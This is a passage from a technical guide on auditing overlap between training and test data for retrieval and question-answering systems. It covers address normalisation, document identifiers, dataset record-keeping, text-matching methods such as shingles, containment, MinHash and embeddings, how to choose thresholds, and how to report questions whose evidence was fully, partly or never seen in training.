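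**Archive copies.** Programs should extract the original address from the text of the archived copy's address, without visiting the archive, because archives move too. *Where Did the Web Archive Go?* followed 1,981 archived pages from four archives that had moved, and classed 537 as missing because the capture date, status code or original address no longer matched.

### When the address and the text disagree

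Even perfect normalisation leaves two opposite errors. Different addresses can carry the same text, and one address can carry different text over time.

Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, found many near-identical web pages whose addresses differed only in their parameters. In one pair, two links to the same blog post pointed to different reader comments, a difference that removing a list of known tracking parameters would not eliminate. Another pair differed by a session number before the question mark, which a rule that edited only the parameters after the question mark would miss. Copies of a news agency story on several newspapers' sites, and mirrors of Wikipedia, can be found only by comparing their text, because nothing in their addresses connects them.

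Penedo and colleagues also found that successive web crawls often revisited addresses whose content had not changed, so they kept a list of the addresses they had already used and removed those addresses from later batches. This is a reasonable way to shrink a training corpus, but it would also discard any updated version of a page.

Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) kept those versions in *RefinedGAW*, a dataset drawn from 26 crawls of German academic websites between 2012 and 2025. They removed exact repeats, which reduced 786 million extracted web texts to 111 million. For each remaining text, they recorded the addresses and times at which it appeared and linked it to any different texts from the same address. An evaluator needs this history to tell what a system could have learned from a page. If editors added the paragraph about Booth's curls after the training data was collected,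 a question about his curls still has source overlap with the question about his height, but the training passage could not have contained the answer about his curls.

Idahl and colleagues' comparison with other German datasets gives some idea of how often address and text disagree:

| German documents in RefinedGAW | Compared with | Same address | Similar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | FineWeb2 | 6.17% | 11.32% |
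| PDFs | FinePDFs | 16.92% | 15.57% |

At least 5% of the web pages had similar text in FineWeb2 but no matching address. Some of these text matches will be false, because the method doesn't verify the candidates it returns. More PDFs matched by address than by text, so at least 1.3% had a matching address but no similar text. Some of those files had probably changed, though differences in text extraction could also explain the missing text matches.

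In an audit, a missed match puts a seen question into a test slice that should be free of shared sources. A false match removes a usable question from the slice, which matters less unless the test set is small. A clean test slice therefore calls for looser matching than RFC 3986 does. The standard's caution makes sense for a browser, which must not show someone the wrong page. A sensible compromise is to compute both a strict key, using only the rewrites that the standard allows, and a loose key, using every step. If the overlap is 40% with the strict key and 43% with the loose key, the choice of rules hardly matters.

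### Site, page, section or revision

Two records can also share a source in a broader or narrower sense than citing the same page.

| Unit | What it catches | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Facts and phrasing that recur across a site | Treats unrelated pages as one source |
| Page | Questions about different paragraphs of one article | Misses copies at other addresses |
| Section | Questions that probably rely on the same passage | Misses facts repeated elsewhere on the page |
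| Revision | Questions written from exactly the same version | Treats a page with one corrected comma as a new source |

Matching by site is useless for Natural Questions because all its evidence comes from Wikipedia, so every test question would count as seen. It makes more sense for a collection of company help sites, where many pages repeat the same instructions.

"Site" also needs a definition. Żatuchin counted 23,399 hosts and 21,033 registrable domains, which are names that an organisation can register, such as `wikipedia.org`. Grouping by domain joins Wikipedia's language editions, which makes sense for counting publishers, but it also joins a Lithuanian business newspaper at `vz.lt` with a separate service at `rekvizitai.vz.lt`. Neither hosts nor domains reliably identify owners, since one publisher can have several domains.

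The page is the best default unit for matching. It fits the definition of source overlap, and it catches the pair of questions about Booth's height and curls even if they came from different sections. Revision numbers are better as an additional field than as the matching key. If the training questions came from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and the test questions from a 2019 copy, matching by revision would miss any overlap on pages edited in between, even where the evidence paragraph was unchanged.

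### Identifiers that outlast an address

Some sources have identifiers that make most of these steps unnecessary. Every Wikipedia article has a page number, which stays the same when editors rename the article, and every saved version has a revision number. Each language edition numbers its pages separately, so the key must include the edition. Academic papers usually have a DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers register. The same DOI can be written in several forms, so `https://doi.org/10.1000/xyz` and `doi:10.1000/xyz` should both become `10.1000/xyz`.

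A DOI alone still misses many copies, because researchers often post a preprint, publish a journal version and deposit another copy in a university repository. Owusu (2026), in *Africa-Papers*, a collection of 844,807 academic papers, handles this by checking four keys in order:

1. The DOI, without prefixes or trailing characters.
2. The title, without punctuation, spaces or accents.
3. The repository's own identifier for the paper.
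4. A SHA-256 hash of the downloaded file, a fingerprint that changes if any byte changes.

The procedure discarded 145,421 duplicates. Owusu does not report how many each key found or how many were false matches, so the total is little help in deciding which keys to trust. Titles probably carry the highest risk of false matches, since many different articles are titled "Editorial". The file hash can miss duplicates. After Idahl and colleagues had removed byte-identical PDFs, 2.4 million of the remaining 13 million extracted texts were still exact repeats.

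Africa-Papers needed only to decide whether to keep a file, but an audit should store all four keys and record which ones produced each match, so that someone can check the matches that rest on a title alone. Matching should also be transitive. If a preprint shares a title with a journal article, and the article shares a DOI with a repository copy, all three belong in one group.

### What to record when building a dataset

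None of this is possible if the dataset's builders threw the information away. In *MedAstra*, Khatibi, Wang and Rahmani (2026) describe a system that answers spoken medical questions and report what is missing from its surviving files. For the evidence collection, they could not recover the source addresses and releases, the number of documents, or how the documents had been cleaned and cut into passages. They also lacked lists of the questions in each split and a full list of the fine-tuning examples. They conclude that without these records, nobody can reliably distinguish better retrieval from contamination by the answers.

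Their proposed inventory, with additions for the address problems above, would contain:

- **Addresses:** the original address, the final one after redirects, and any declared canonical address.
- **Identifiers:** the Wikipedia edition, page number and revision number, or the DOI, where they exist.
- **Source and release:** for example, which dated copy of Wikipedia supplied the page.
- **Time of capture:** when someone fetched the copy, which may be well before the question. In most rounds of one of Chen and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's tool answered from a copy more than ten days old.
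- **Text and hashes:** the evidence passage, its position on the page, and hashes of the text the retriever searched and the text the reader received. These can differ. MedAstra's index used each document's full text for search but kept only the first 200 characters for the reader.
- **Processing:** the rules for cleaning documents and dividing them into passages.
- **Split membership:** the identifiers of all training, development and test questions, and the source article behind each. Khatibi and colleagues recommend splitting by source question or article before generating spoken or noisy variants, so that versions of one item cannot end up on both sides.
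- **Licence terms:** these determine whether the builders can publish the text or only its hashes.

For an older dataset, an evaluator can sometimes restore the missing fields from the original release. For the open-domain version of Natural Questions, matching each question's text against the full dataset should recover the source page for most questions.

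## Matching evidence text

Address matching misses copies of a passage on other websites, so auditors also compare the texts themselves. They have four main ways to do this, listed here from strictest to loosest:

| Method | What counts as a match | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing | The passages are identical after normalisation | Any changed word, and passages cut at different points |
| Shared sentences | One long sentence is identical in both | Copies with a small edit in every sentence |
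| Shingles | The passages share enough short word sequences | Paraphrases and translations |
| Embeddings | A neural network gives the passages similar vectors | A short shared passage inside a long text |

### Identical passages and identical sentences

Identical texts always have the same hash, and normalising them first removes trivial differences. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) describes an audit that converts text to lower case, strips punctuation and collapses repeated spaces before hashing. In *From Zero to Hero*, Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026) go further, replacing every digit in a collection of Armenian news with a zero. That works for finding reprints, but in an evidence audit it would match two annual reports that differ only in their figures, and the questions may ask about those figures.

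Hashing produces almost no false matches, but it misses many copies. In *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), hashing without normalisation identified 5.81% of 13,197 chatbot prompts as duplicates, while a near-duplicate search identified 31.32%. Hashing also fails when two datasets split the same page differently. If one stores paragraphs and the other stores 100-word blocks, their hashes will rarely match.

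Comparing sentences instead of whole passages solves the cutting problem. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* counted shared sentences of at least eight words and found an overlap of 97.8% for MuSiQue's question groups, but only 26.6% of MuSiQue's passages shared a sentence with the training data. The group figure is higher because each question comes with 20 passages, and a match in any one of them flags the whole group. If each passage had an independent 26.6% chance of matching, more than 99% of questions would be flagged. Many of the 20 passages are distractors, so the 97.8% is a poor measure of how often the evidence for an answer was in the training data. An audit should compare only the passages that the dataset records as evidence.

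### Jaccard similarity and containment

Copies with small edits call for a measure of partial overlap. The usual approach breaks each text into shingles, which are overlapping sequences of a few words. "Booth shot the president in Washington" contains two five-word shingles, "Booth shot the president in" and "shot the president in Washington". If *A* and *B* are the sets of shingles in two texts, then

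$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad C(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}$$

*J* is the Jaccard similarity, the fraction of the shingles in *A* or *B* that occur in both texts. *C* is the containment of *A* in *B*, the fraction of *A*'s shingles that also occur in *B*.

Containment is a better measure than Jaccard similarity when one text may be much longer than the other. Suppose a 60-word evidence passage appears word for word in a 1,000-word page, and no shingle repeats. The passage has 56 five-word shingles and the page has 996, including all 56 from the passage. Containment is 56/56, or 1.0, but Jaccard similarity is only 56/996, or about 0.06. With a Jaccard threshold of 0.8, the passage would match only if the page had 74 words or fewer.

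In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) used both measures on a collection of almost 300,000 Polish documents from 1800 to 1918. After removing duplicates with a Jaccard threshold of 0.8, Kocur drew 2,944 documents at random for testing and computed the share of each one's five-word shingles that occurred anywhere in the training documents. The share was at least 0.9 for 51 test documents. These included newspaper issues that libraries had catalogued twice, whose copies had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.75, and a book that two libraries had scanned.

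Kocur moved every test document with a containment of 0.5 or more to the training set, then measured again, because each move gives the remaining test documents more training text to match. By the third measurement, Kocur had moved 180 documents and the highest containment was 0.495. The newspaper copies are easier to detect than a passage inside a page, since a Jaccard threshold of 0.7 could also have found them. They still show that a collection can pass a standard duplicate check and have nearly complete copies on both sides of the split.

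Kocur compared each document with the whole training set, so common phrases from many unrelated documents could add up and raise its containment score. For evidence overlap, it is better to compare passages one pair at a time. Containment also depends on the direction of the comparison. If a training record keeps only a 20-word sentence from a 60-word test passage, it contains 16 of the passage's 56 five-word sequences, so the passage's containment in the record is 0.29, while the sentence's containment in the passage is 1.0. Keeping the larger value avoids missing such pairs. An auditor can then check whether the shared words include the sentence that answers the test question.

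The longer the shingles, the fewer edits two passages can differ by and still match. Changing one word in the middle of a passage alters five shingles if each is five words long, and thirteen if each is thirteen words long. The table shows the effect on two versions of a 60-word passage when the changed words are far apart.

| Words changed | Containment, five-word shingles | Jaccard, five-word shingles | Containment, thirteen-word shingles |
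|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.19 |

GPT-3's contamination analysis used thirteen-word sequences, which rarely match by chance even in a huge web corpus. Five-word shingles (overlapping sequences of five words) are a better default for comparing evidence passages, because far fewer pairs could match by accident.

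### Finding candidate pairs with MinHash

Comparing 10,000 test passages with 100,000 training passages takes a billion comparisons. MinHash reduces the work by replacing each text's shingles with a short list of numbers, called a signature:

1. Use a hash function to turn every shingle in the text into a number, and keep only the smallest result.
2. Repeat with other hash functions, keeping one number from each.
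3. Count how often two signatures have the same number in the same position.

The smallest hash value across two texts is equally likely to come from any of their shingles. Both texts have this value as their minimum when it comes from a shingle they share, which happens with probability *J*. The fraction of hash functions that give both texts the same minimum therefore estimates their Jaccard similarity, with a standard error of √(*J*(1 − *J*)/*k*) for *k* functions. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a collection of Somali web pages, uses 64 functions, so the standard error is about 0.06 when *J* is 0.5.

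A further step, banding, avoids comparing most of the signatures. It divides each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers and considers only pairs that agree on every number in at least one band. A pair with Jaccard similarity *s* agrees on a given band with probability *s^r* and fails to agree on any band with probability (1 − *s^r*)*^b*. The chance that it becomes a candidate is therefore

$$P(\text{candidate}) = 1 - (1 - s^r)^b$$

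This probability rises most steeply near *s* = (1/*b*)^(1/*r*), which people usually call the threshold. Arakelyan and colleagues use 14 bands of 8 numbers, which puts it at (1/14)^(1/8), or about 0.72. They chose a value below the usual 0.8 because newspapers edit the agency stories they reprint, and a threshold of 0.8 misses most of those reprints. The formula gives these chances of becoming a candidate for three published settings:

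| True Jaccard similarity | 8 bands of 8 (Kocur) | 14 bands of 8 (Arakelyan and colleagues) | 16 bands of 4 (*SomaliWeb v1*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 5% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 13% | 21% | 89% |
| 0.7 | 38% | 56% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Whether a search finds a pair near the threshold depends partly on chance. Arakelyan and colleagues ran a second program with the same bands but different shingles on 100,000 articles, and the two programs agreed on 99.2% of them. The groups of duplicates that both programs found had a median Jaccard similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.62 for those that only one found.

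A second check can remove the false candidates. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) also uses 14 bands of 8, but accepts a candidate only if its estimated similarity exceeds 0.8. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an exact check of each candidate and notes that this cannot recover pairs the search missed. The bands should therefore be loose enough to catch pairs below the similarity threshold for accepting a match.

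Banding on Jaccard similarity is unsuitable for finding a passage inside a page. With 14 bands of 8, the 60-word passage and its 1,000-word page have about a one in 700 million chance of becoming a candidate pair. *INFUSER* (2026) adds a second search and checks its candidates by estimated containment. For most question-answering datasets, it is simpler to build a lookup table that maps every training shingle to the passages that contain it. A hundred thousand passages of 100 words have at most 9.6 million five-word shingles, which an ordinary computer can hold in memory. An auditor can then compute containment exactly and keep MinHash for much larger collections.

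### Comparing word overlap with neural methods

Embeddings represent texts as vectors, as a dense retriever does. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so embeddings can match passages that have hardly any wording in common. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

*Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known comparison with word-based methods, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It used American newspapers, which often reprinted the same agency stories. Annotators read every front-page article from 973 newspapers on four days between 1930 and 1974 and grouped those from the same original story. Reprints appeared within a day or so of each other, so the annotators could look for every copy, which is rarely possible in a large collection. Cuts and scanning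 errors had changed the copies so much that their average Jaccard similarity, measured on five-word sequences, was only 0.23, and 31% of the pairs had no fifteen-word sequence in common.

Silcock and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well each method's groups matched the annotators'. A score of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. MinHash scored 73.7 and a full comparison of shingles scored 75.0. A network they trained on labelled duplicates scored 91.5, and adding a second network that processes both texts together raised this to 93.7. The same kind of network without the extra training scored only 70, so the advantage came from that training rather than from using embeddings.

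The trained network also found more leaks between training and test sets than MinHash did in modern data. Silcock and colleagues compared a large collection of online news with ReCoRD, a reading test based on news articles. The network matched 519 of ReCoRD's 7,132 texts and MinHash matched two, partly because MinHash was run with a strict Jaccard threshold of 0.8 on ten-word shingles. Only 3% of a hand-checked sample of the network's matches were wrong.

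Olsen, Lison and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *FindMyText*, a newer comparison of methods for finding copied passages in Wikipedia, scientific papers and web pages. Their method keeps a sample of each text's shingle hashes, with their positions, and looks for chains of matches in the same order and with similar spacing. They measured how well each method's scores separated copies from non-copies, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On Wikipedia, the chains scored 0.999, a plain count of shared hashes 0.748, MinHash 0.357 and embeddings 0.000.

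The embeddings scored zero because they always rated paraphrases as closer to the original than true copies, and the test counted paraphrases as non-copies. The true copies were lightly edited fragments of about half a page, surrounded by unrelated text. The non-copies were whole articles that a program had paraphrased and reordered until no shared run was longer than a sentence or two. Ranking these paraphrases higher is a mistake in a copyright search, but a paraphrase of the Booth paragraph that still names George Alfred Townsend gives away the answer just as the original does. Chains are a good way to find where a passage was copied, but this result gives little reason to avoid embeddings when looking for reworded evidence.

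Embeddings produce many false matches. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of an open language model for tasks equivalent to those in two programming benchmarks. Even among pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were true equivalents, so they used embeddings to find candidates and a language model to judge them. Word-based methods instead missed true matches, and none that they tried removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed equivalents. Programming tasks are an extreme case, because two tasks can need the same algorithm and share no wording, while evidence passages usually share at least names and dates.

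A sensible evidence audit accepts matches with high containment directly, then uses embeddings to suggest further pairs for a person or a language model to judge. The auditor can ask the judge whether the training passage contains the answer to the test question. Long pages should be split into passages before matching. Silcock and colleagues' network took only the first 512 tokens of each article as input, so it would have missed anything later in the text.

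### Thresholds in recent audits

Ni, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt2Skill*, give unusually complete rules for matching text. Their system collects practice questions online and uses them to improve a language model's written instructions, so they checked whether it had collected any test material. They flagged a test passage of at least 20 tokens if the practice data contained all of it, or at least 80% of its five-token shingles. For questions of at least eight tokens, the threshold was a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or a character similarity of 0.9. They did not count a matching answer alone as overlap.

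The study found no matches, which is reassuring but not conclusive. The 80% coverage rule allows two scattered word changes in a 60-word passage but not three, so it can miss lightly edited copies, and the study does not report testing its rules on known copies. For the test based on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the listed sources included HotpotQA, which also draws on Wikipedia. But most runs fetched little or nothing from HotpotQA, so there was less chance of overlap than the list suggests.

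*Infini-gram mini* (2025) measures containment in characters instead of words, as the share of a text's 50-character stretches that occur in a corpus. On reading tasks it checks the passage rather than the question, which is the right choice for evidence. The rules differ widely from one audit to another:

| Audit | What it compares | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | Passages of 20 tokens or more | 80% of five-token shingles shared |
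| Kocur | Whole documents | 50% of five-word shingles shared |
| *Infini-gram mini* | Test questions or reading passages | Clean if under 20% of 50-character stretches occur in the corpus |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Training and evaluation samples | Jaccard similarity of 0.80 on seven-character sequences |
| *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* | Sentences of eight words or more | One identical sentence |

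### Choosing a threshold

A threshold that suits one dataset may fail on another, so an auditor should test it on pairs from the data at hand. This takes an afternoon or two:

1. Run the search with a very low threshold and save every pair's score.
2. Write down what counts as a match, for example "the training passage contains the answer to the test question".
3. Draw a random sample of pairs from each range of scores, with extra pairs near the likely threshold.
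4. Have two people label the pairs without seeing the scores.
5. Multiply each range's share of true matches by the number of pairs in it.

With invented numbers, and 50 labelled pairs from each range, the result might look like this:

| Containment | Pairs found | True matches among 50 | Estimated true matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 600 | 49 | 588 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 300 | 15 | 90 |
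| 0.2 to 0.4 | 2,000 | 1 | 40 |

Precision is the share of accepted pairs that are true matches. At a threshold of 0.8, precision is 98%, but the search misses 290 of an estimated 878 true matches, or 33%. At 0.6, precision is about 94% and the search misses 15%. At 0.4, precision is 76% and the search misses 5%. The 0.4 threshold is probably the best of the three for a clean test slice, where missed matches do more harm than false ones. The 0.6 threshold would give a more accurate count of the evidence the two sets share.

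The estimate for the lowest score range is imprecise. One true match in 50 labeled pairs is compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 11%, or between 1 and roughly 210 of the 2,000 pairs. Ranges that contain many pairs but few matches therefore need more labels. The table also leaves out true matches that scored below 0.2, such as paraphrases and translations. A search with embeddings can find some of these, and an auditor can test the whole procedure by planting edited copies of known passages in the training data.

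Reading the pairs can also show that a high similarity score does not reflect a shared answer. *LARK* (2026) reports a check of 811 mathematics and science test problems against 5,000 training problems. It flagged 31 near-matches, but none of the training answers applied to the matching test problem. The closest pair had a Jaccard similarity of 0.869, but one problem was about the roots of *z*⁴ + *z*² + 1 and the other about *z*⁴ − *z*² + 1.

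If a language model does the labelling, its labels also need checking. Spiesberger and colleagues compared their model's labels with their own hand labels for 190 pairs. The model recognised at least 96% of the pairs they considered equivalent or identical. But when one programming task was only part of the other, it missed 30.4% of the pairs in one benchmark and 16.5% in the second. They therefore present their overlap figures as lower bounds.

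### Boilerplate and very short passages

Cookie notices, navigation menus and standard legal wording can make unrelated pages look alike. One remedy is to delete them before making shingles, as *MixtureVitae* (2025) does with a list of patterns for boilerplate, exam instructions and formatting. Another is to give rare shingles more weight. If *N* is the number of passages and *n_g* the number that contain shingle *g*, a weighted version of containment is

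$$C_w(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{g \in A \cap B} \log(N/n_g)}{\sum_{g \in A} \log(N/n_g)}$$

When shingles are weighted by rarity, a shingle that occurs in every passage has zero weight. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, uses such weights to score overlap with test questions.

*MixtureVitae* removes from its list of test sequences any that also occur in the same benchmark's training split. This is reasonable when searching a separate web corpus for test data, but in an audit of evidence shared between training and test sets, it would remove the overlap the auditor is trying to find.

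Very short passages cause both false matches and misses. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) found 46 exact question matches in one part of a code-search benchmark, all of them generic titles of at most twelve words, such as "Copy an array". Long shingles miss short passages. On three Armenian benchmarks, Arakelyan and colleagues found that only 20% to 53% of the items were long enough for a search on thirteen-word sequences to detect. An audit should report how many passages fall below its minimum length. A reasonable rule for those passages is to count a match only if the text is identical and the source page also matches, because a table cell that reads "5 feet 8 inches" could appear on many unrelated pages.

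### Translations and rewritten passages

Shingles cannot match a passage with its translation. When a dataset includes both languages, the check has to run in both. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in Greek, checked both because its training data contained the English originals of its Greek questions. It found no overlap with its English test sets. Arakelyan and colleagues compared their English source problems with the English originals of the benchmarks, and their Armenian translations with the Armenian versions. If only the translation is available, an auditor can translate the training and test text into one language or use embeddings from a multilingual model, then check the closest pairs by hand.

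The worst overlap in the Greek study came from drawing test and training questions from the same pool of logic puzzles, not from translation. Of 450 logic questions in the original test, 175 shared a thirteen-word sequence with the training data. The developers had assumed that the pool was only for evaluation and had not checked it. Removing the overlapping questions changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points, depending on the version of the model. An audit should therefore cover every source, including those nobody expects to overlap.

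Word matching can also miss rewritten text in the same language. Kocur notes that two editions of a Polish book can share few five-word shingles if their spelling follows different conventions. Modernising the spelling of both before comparing them would help. For a full paraphrase, the best available option is to use embeddings followed by a human or model judge. Even this may miss derived material that keeps few of the original passage's facts, such as a single question and answer, so auditing derived records also requires knowing which source each one came from.

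## Running the audit and reporting how much is shared

Matching produces a long list of pairs, each linking a passage behind a test question to a passage behind a training question. To turn the list into figures that a reader can judge, the auditor first works out how much of each test question's evidence the training questions also used:

$$s(q) = \frac{|E_q \cap T|}{|E_q|}$$

Here *E_q* is the set of evidence passages for test question *q*, and *T* is the set of passages that match the evidence of at least one training question. A question is **fully seen** if *s* is 1, **unseen** if *s* is 0, and **partly seen** if *s* is in between. The same formula works for source overlap, with pages in place of passages.

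Some records do not identify the passage that supports the answer. These questions need a separate count, because adding them to the unseen group would make the overlap look smaller than it is.

### Questions that need several passages

The question about John Wilkes Booth's height relies on one paragraph, so *s* can only be 0 or 1. Many newer datasets contain questions that combine several facts. One example from Huang and colleagues is "Which dynasty did the father of Burma's 1171-1174 monarch belong to?" A system has to identify the king (Naratheinkha), then his father (Narathu), then the father's dynasty (Pagan).

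Suppose each fact has its own passage, and training used only the passage about Narathu's dynasty. Then *s* is 1/3. The question is partly seen, because training used the passage with the final answer, but the system still has to work out who the king and his father were. If training had used only the passage that identifies the king, *s* would also be 1/3, but training would have helped the system much less. It is therefore worth also recording whether training used the passage with the final answer.

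The middle class also makes datasets easier to compare. The table shows what would happen if training used 20% of all evidence passages, spread randomly across the test questions.

| Passages per question | Fully seen | Partly seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 2 | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 48% | 51% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 59% | 41% |

The same rate of passage reuse can produce different overlap figures, depending on how overlap is counted. If any shared passage counts, an auditor would report 20% for the one-passage questions and 59% for the four-passage questions. If every passage must match, the figures would be 20% and 0.2%.

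### A dataset with no repeated questions

Huang and colleagues published unusually full overlap counts for the data behind their search agent. They trained it on 14,000 questions and kept 1,200 others for development:

| Development questions that | Number | Share of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| repeat a training question | 0 | 0% |
| are fully seen | 225 | 18.8% |
| are partly seen | 282 | 23.5% |
| are unseen | 693 | 57.8% |
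| share a page with training | 531 | 44.3% |
| share an answer entity with training | 606 | 50.5% |

The overlap comes from how they drew the split. They began with pairs of people, places or things that appear in the same Wikipedia sentence and are linked in Wikidata, a public database of facts, by a relation such as "father of". A program joined these relations into questions of one to four steps and kept the supporting paragraph for each relation. This gave 86,681 usable questions of ten structural types. From each type, the program set aside some questions for development and took training questions from the rest. It split the data by question, but one fact can be a step in many questions, so the same paragraphs ended up in both sets.

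Reused passages tended to occur together in the same questions. The development set has 693 unseen questions and 225 fully seen ones. If each step had its own passage and chance alone decided which passages training had used, a set with that many unseen questions would have only about 50 fully seen ones. Only 150 of the development questions are of the type that needs a single piece of evidence, so at least 75 of the fully seen questions needed more than one. Reused passages probably cluster because two questions often share several consecutive steps, such as a king, his father and the father's dynasty, and differ only in where they start or finish.

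**Why the counts differ.** Huang and colleagues identify each passage by its page and paragraph, so all 507 questions with seen evidence also share a page with training. Another 24 share a page but rely on a different paragraph. The answer count is larger because one country or famous person can be the answer to questions about many pages. At least 75 questions share an answer entity with training but no page. Of the 693 unseen questions, at least 99 share an answer entity with training.

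These are minimum figures because the paper gives totals but not how they intersect. The number of questions that share neither a page nor an answer entity could be anywhere from 63 to 594. A file with one row per question would give the exact number.

In these counts, a passage is unseen if no training question lists it as evidence, but the agent may still have read it during training. The agent attempted each training question five times, and each search returned three passages of about 100 words. After training, the agents averaged about 2.5 searches per question. At that rate, one pass through the training data would retrieve about half a million passages, including many repeats. The training loss excludes the search results, so the model should be less likely to memorise them than a reader trained on every token. Even so, with a log of everything the agent retrieved, an auditor could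 separately count the passages that were retrieved but never listed as evidence.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the shared evidence limits what the development set can show about generalisation. They keep this set separate from their main results, which come from seven public benchmarks, and use it to compare how much of the required evidence two agents find. The agent rewarded for retrieving the annotated passages found all the evidence for 167 questions, compared with 142 for the agent rewarded only for its answers. The first agent found none of the evidence for 551 questions, and the second found none for 616.

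They do not report accuracy separately for fully seen, partly seen and unseen questions. The improvement in retrieval could therefore come entirely from the 507 questions with seen evidence, where training had rewarded the first agent for finding some of the same passages, or it could be just as large on the unseen questions. The published overlap counts cover only the development set, although several of the seven benchmarks also draw on Wikipedia.

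### Percentages of questions and of passages

Measured overlap can depend heavily on whether the audit counts question groups or passages. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* reports that 97.8% of MuSiQue's question groups overlap with the training data, compared with 26.6% of its passages. A reader who saw only the first figure might discard the dataset, while one who saw only the second might assume that about three quarters of the questions were clean.

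The share of questions whose evidence overlaps probably lies between the two. MuSiQue's questions need two to four supporting passages. If those passages match the training data as often as the distractors do, at least one will match in 46% of the questions that need two passages and 71% of those that need four. These figures are a rough guess.

Page-level overlap can also understate the share of questions affected. If 50 test questions rely on one page that training also used, and another 50 each rely on a different page that training did not use, only one of the 51 pages overlaps (2%), but half the questions rely on it. A page-level figure, such as the 79% that Kwiatkowski and colleagues found for Natural Questions, therefore cannot be used as the share of test questions that rely on pages seen in training.

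A good report gives both rates and the counts used to calculate them, and states whether a passage used by several questions counts once or several times. It also gives numbers for the datasets with little overlap. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* describes the overlap as "low" for two of its six test datasets, which could mean 1% or 10%.

### Checking every dataset in the training mixture

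The training data behind those MuSiQue figures was Natural Questions, a separate dataset. The two overlap because both take their text from Wikipedia. A benchmark's sources can appear in training even when none of its questions do, though researchers often treat such a benchmark as new to the system. For example, a search agent trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA can retrieve pages that were in its training data when it is tested on MuSiQue.

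The same audit found no overlap for two test datasets whose text could not have been in Natural Questions. One consists of invented news stories, and the other uses Wikipedia articles created after July 2026.

But the audit covers only part of the system. The scorer in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* judges whether a set of passages is enough to answer a question. It has three components, and only the one that looks for a possible answer in each passage was trained on Natural Questions. The other two were fitted on 13,600 records from six datasets, including HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. For the MuSiQue test, the researchers left MuSiQue's records out of this mixture but kept HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0, which also use Wikipedia. They report no passage audit for the mixture, so the overlap for the whole system may be higher than the published figures.

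An auditor should check each training dataset separately and then all of them together, because the separate results do not add up. Here is an invented example with 1,000 test questions:

| Training data | Fully seen | Partly seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 120 | 180 | 700 |
| Dataset B | 30 | 110 | 860 |
| A and B together | 170 | 230 | 600 |

Adding the first two rows would give at most 150 fully seen questions. The other 20 each have some evidence in A and the rest in B, so checking either set alone would miss that they are fully seen. If the retriever trained only on A and the reader on both, the first row applies to the retriever and the last row to the reader.

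### Records made from other records

Developers often enlarge a dataset by rewriting its records or generating new ones from them. If they split the data afterwards, a record can end up in the training set and its rewritten copy in the test set, or the reverse. Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, measured how many such pairs a text search misses. They sorted Reddit posts into four mental-health categories, but the same problem arises in question answering with generated questions and paraphrased passages.

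The collection had 149,195 original posts and 113,081 altered copies, made by replacing words with synonyms and deleting words at random. After a random split, the 26,228 test records went through two checks. The first was a MinHash search with five-word shingles and a Jaccard threshold of 0.8. The second grouped each original post with its copies and flagged any test record whose group also had a member in the training set.

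| Result | Test records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the text search | 7,622 | 29.1% of all test records |
| Linked to training through a common original | 13,164 | 50.2% of all test records |
| Still linked after removing the text matches | 5,588 | 30.0% of the remaining 18,606 |

The text search found only 7,576 of the 13,164 linked records (58%), but nearly everything it flagged was a real link. Its threshold was therefore too strict for these copies.

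Of the linked records, 11,219 were altered copies and 1,945 were original posts that had a copy in the training set. Searching the test set only for altered records would have missed the original posts.

The overall rate of 50.2% combines categories with very different rates. The developers had made no copies of posts about suicidal ideation, which make up almost half the test set, and none of those records were linked. In the three categories with copies, 97.5% of test records were linked. The rate was 100% for schizophrenia, because the developers had expanded 500 original posts into 35,000 records. Auditors should therefore report overlap rates by category or question type whenever the developers treated the types differently.

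The second check may have matched some copies to the wrong original where several originals are nearly identical. The dataset did not record which post each copy came from, so Boulila and colleagues assigned each copy to the original in its category with the highest TF-IDF similarity. The matches were generally very close, with a median similarity above 0.98 in every category, and only nine copies had a best match below 0.5. The main advantage over the ordinary text search was knowing that every altered record must have an original somewhere.

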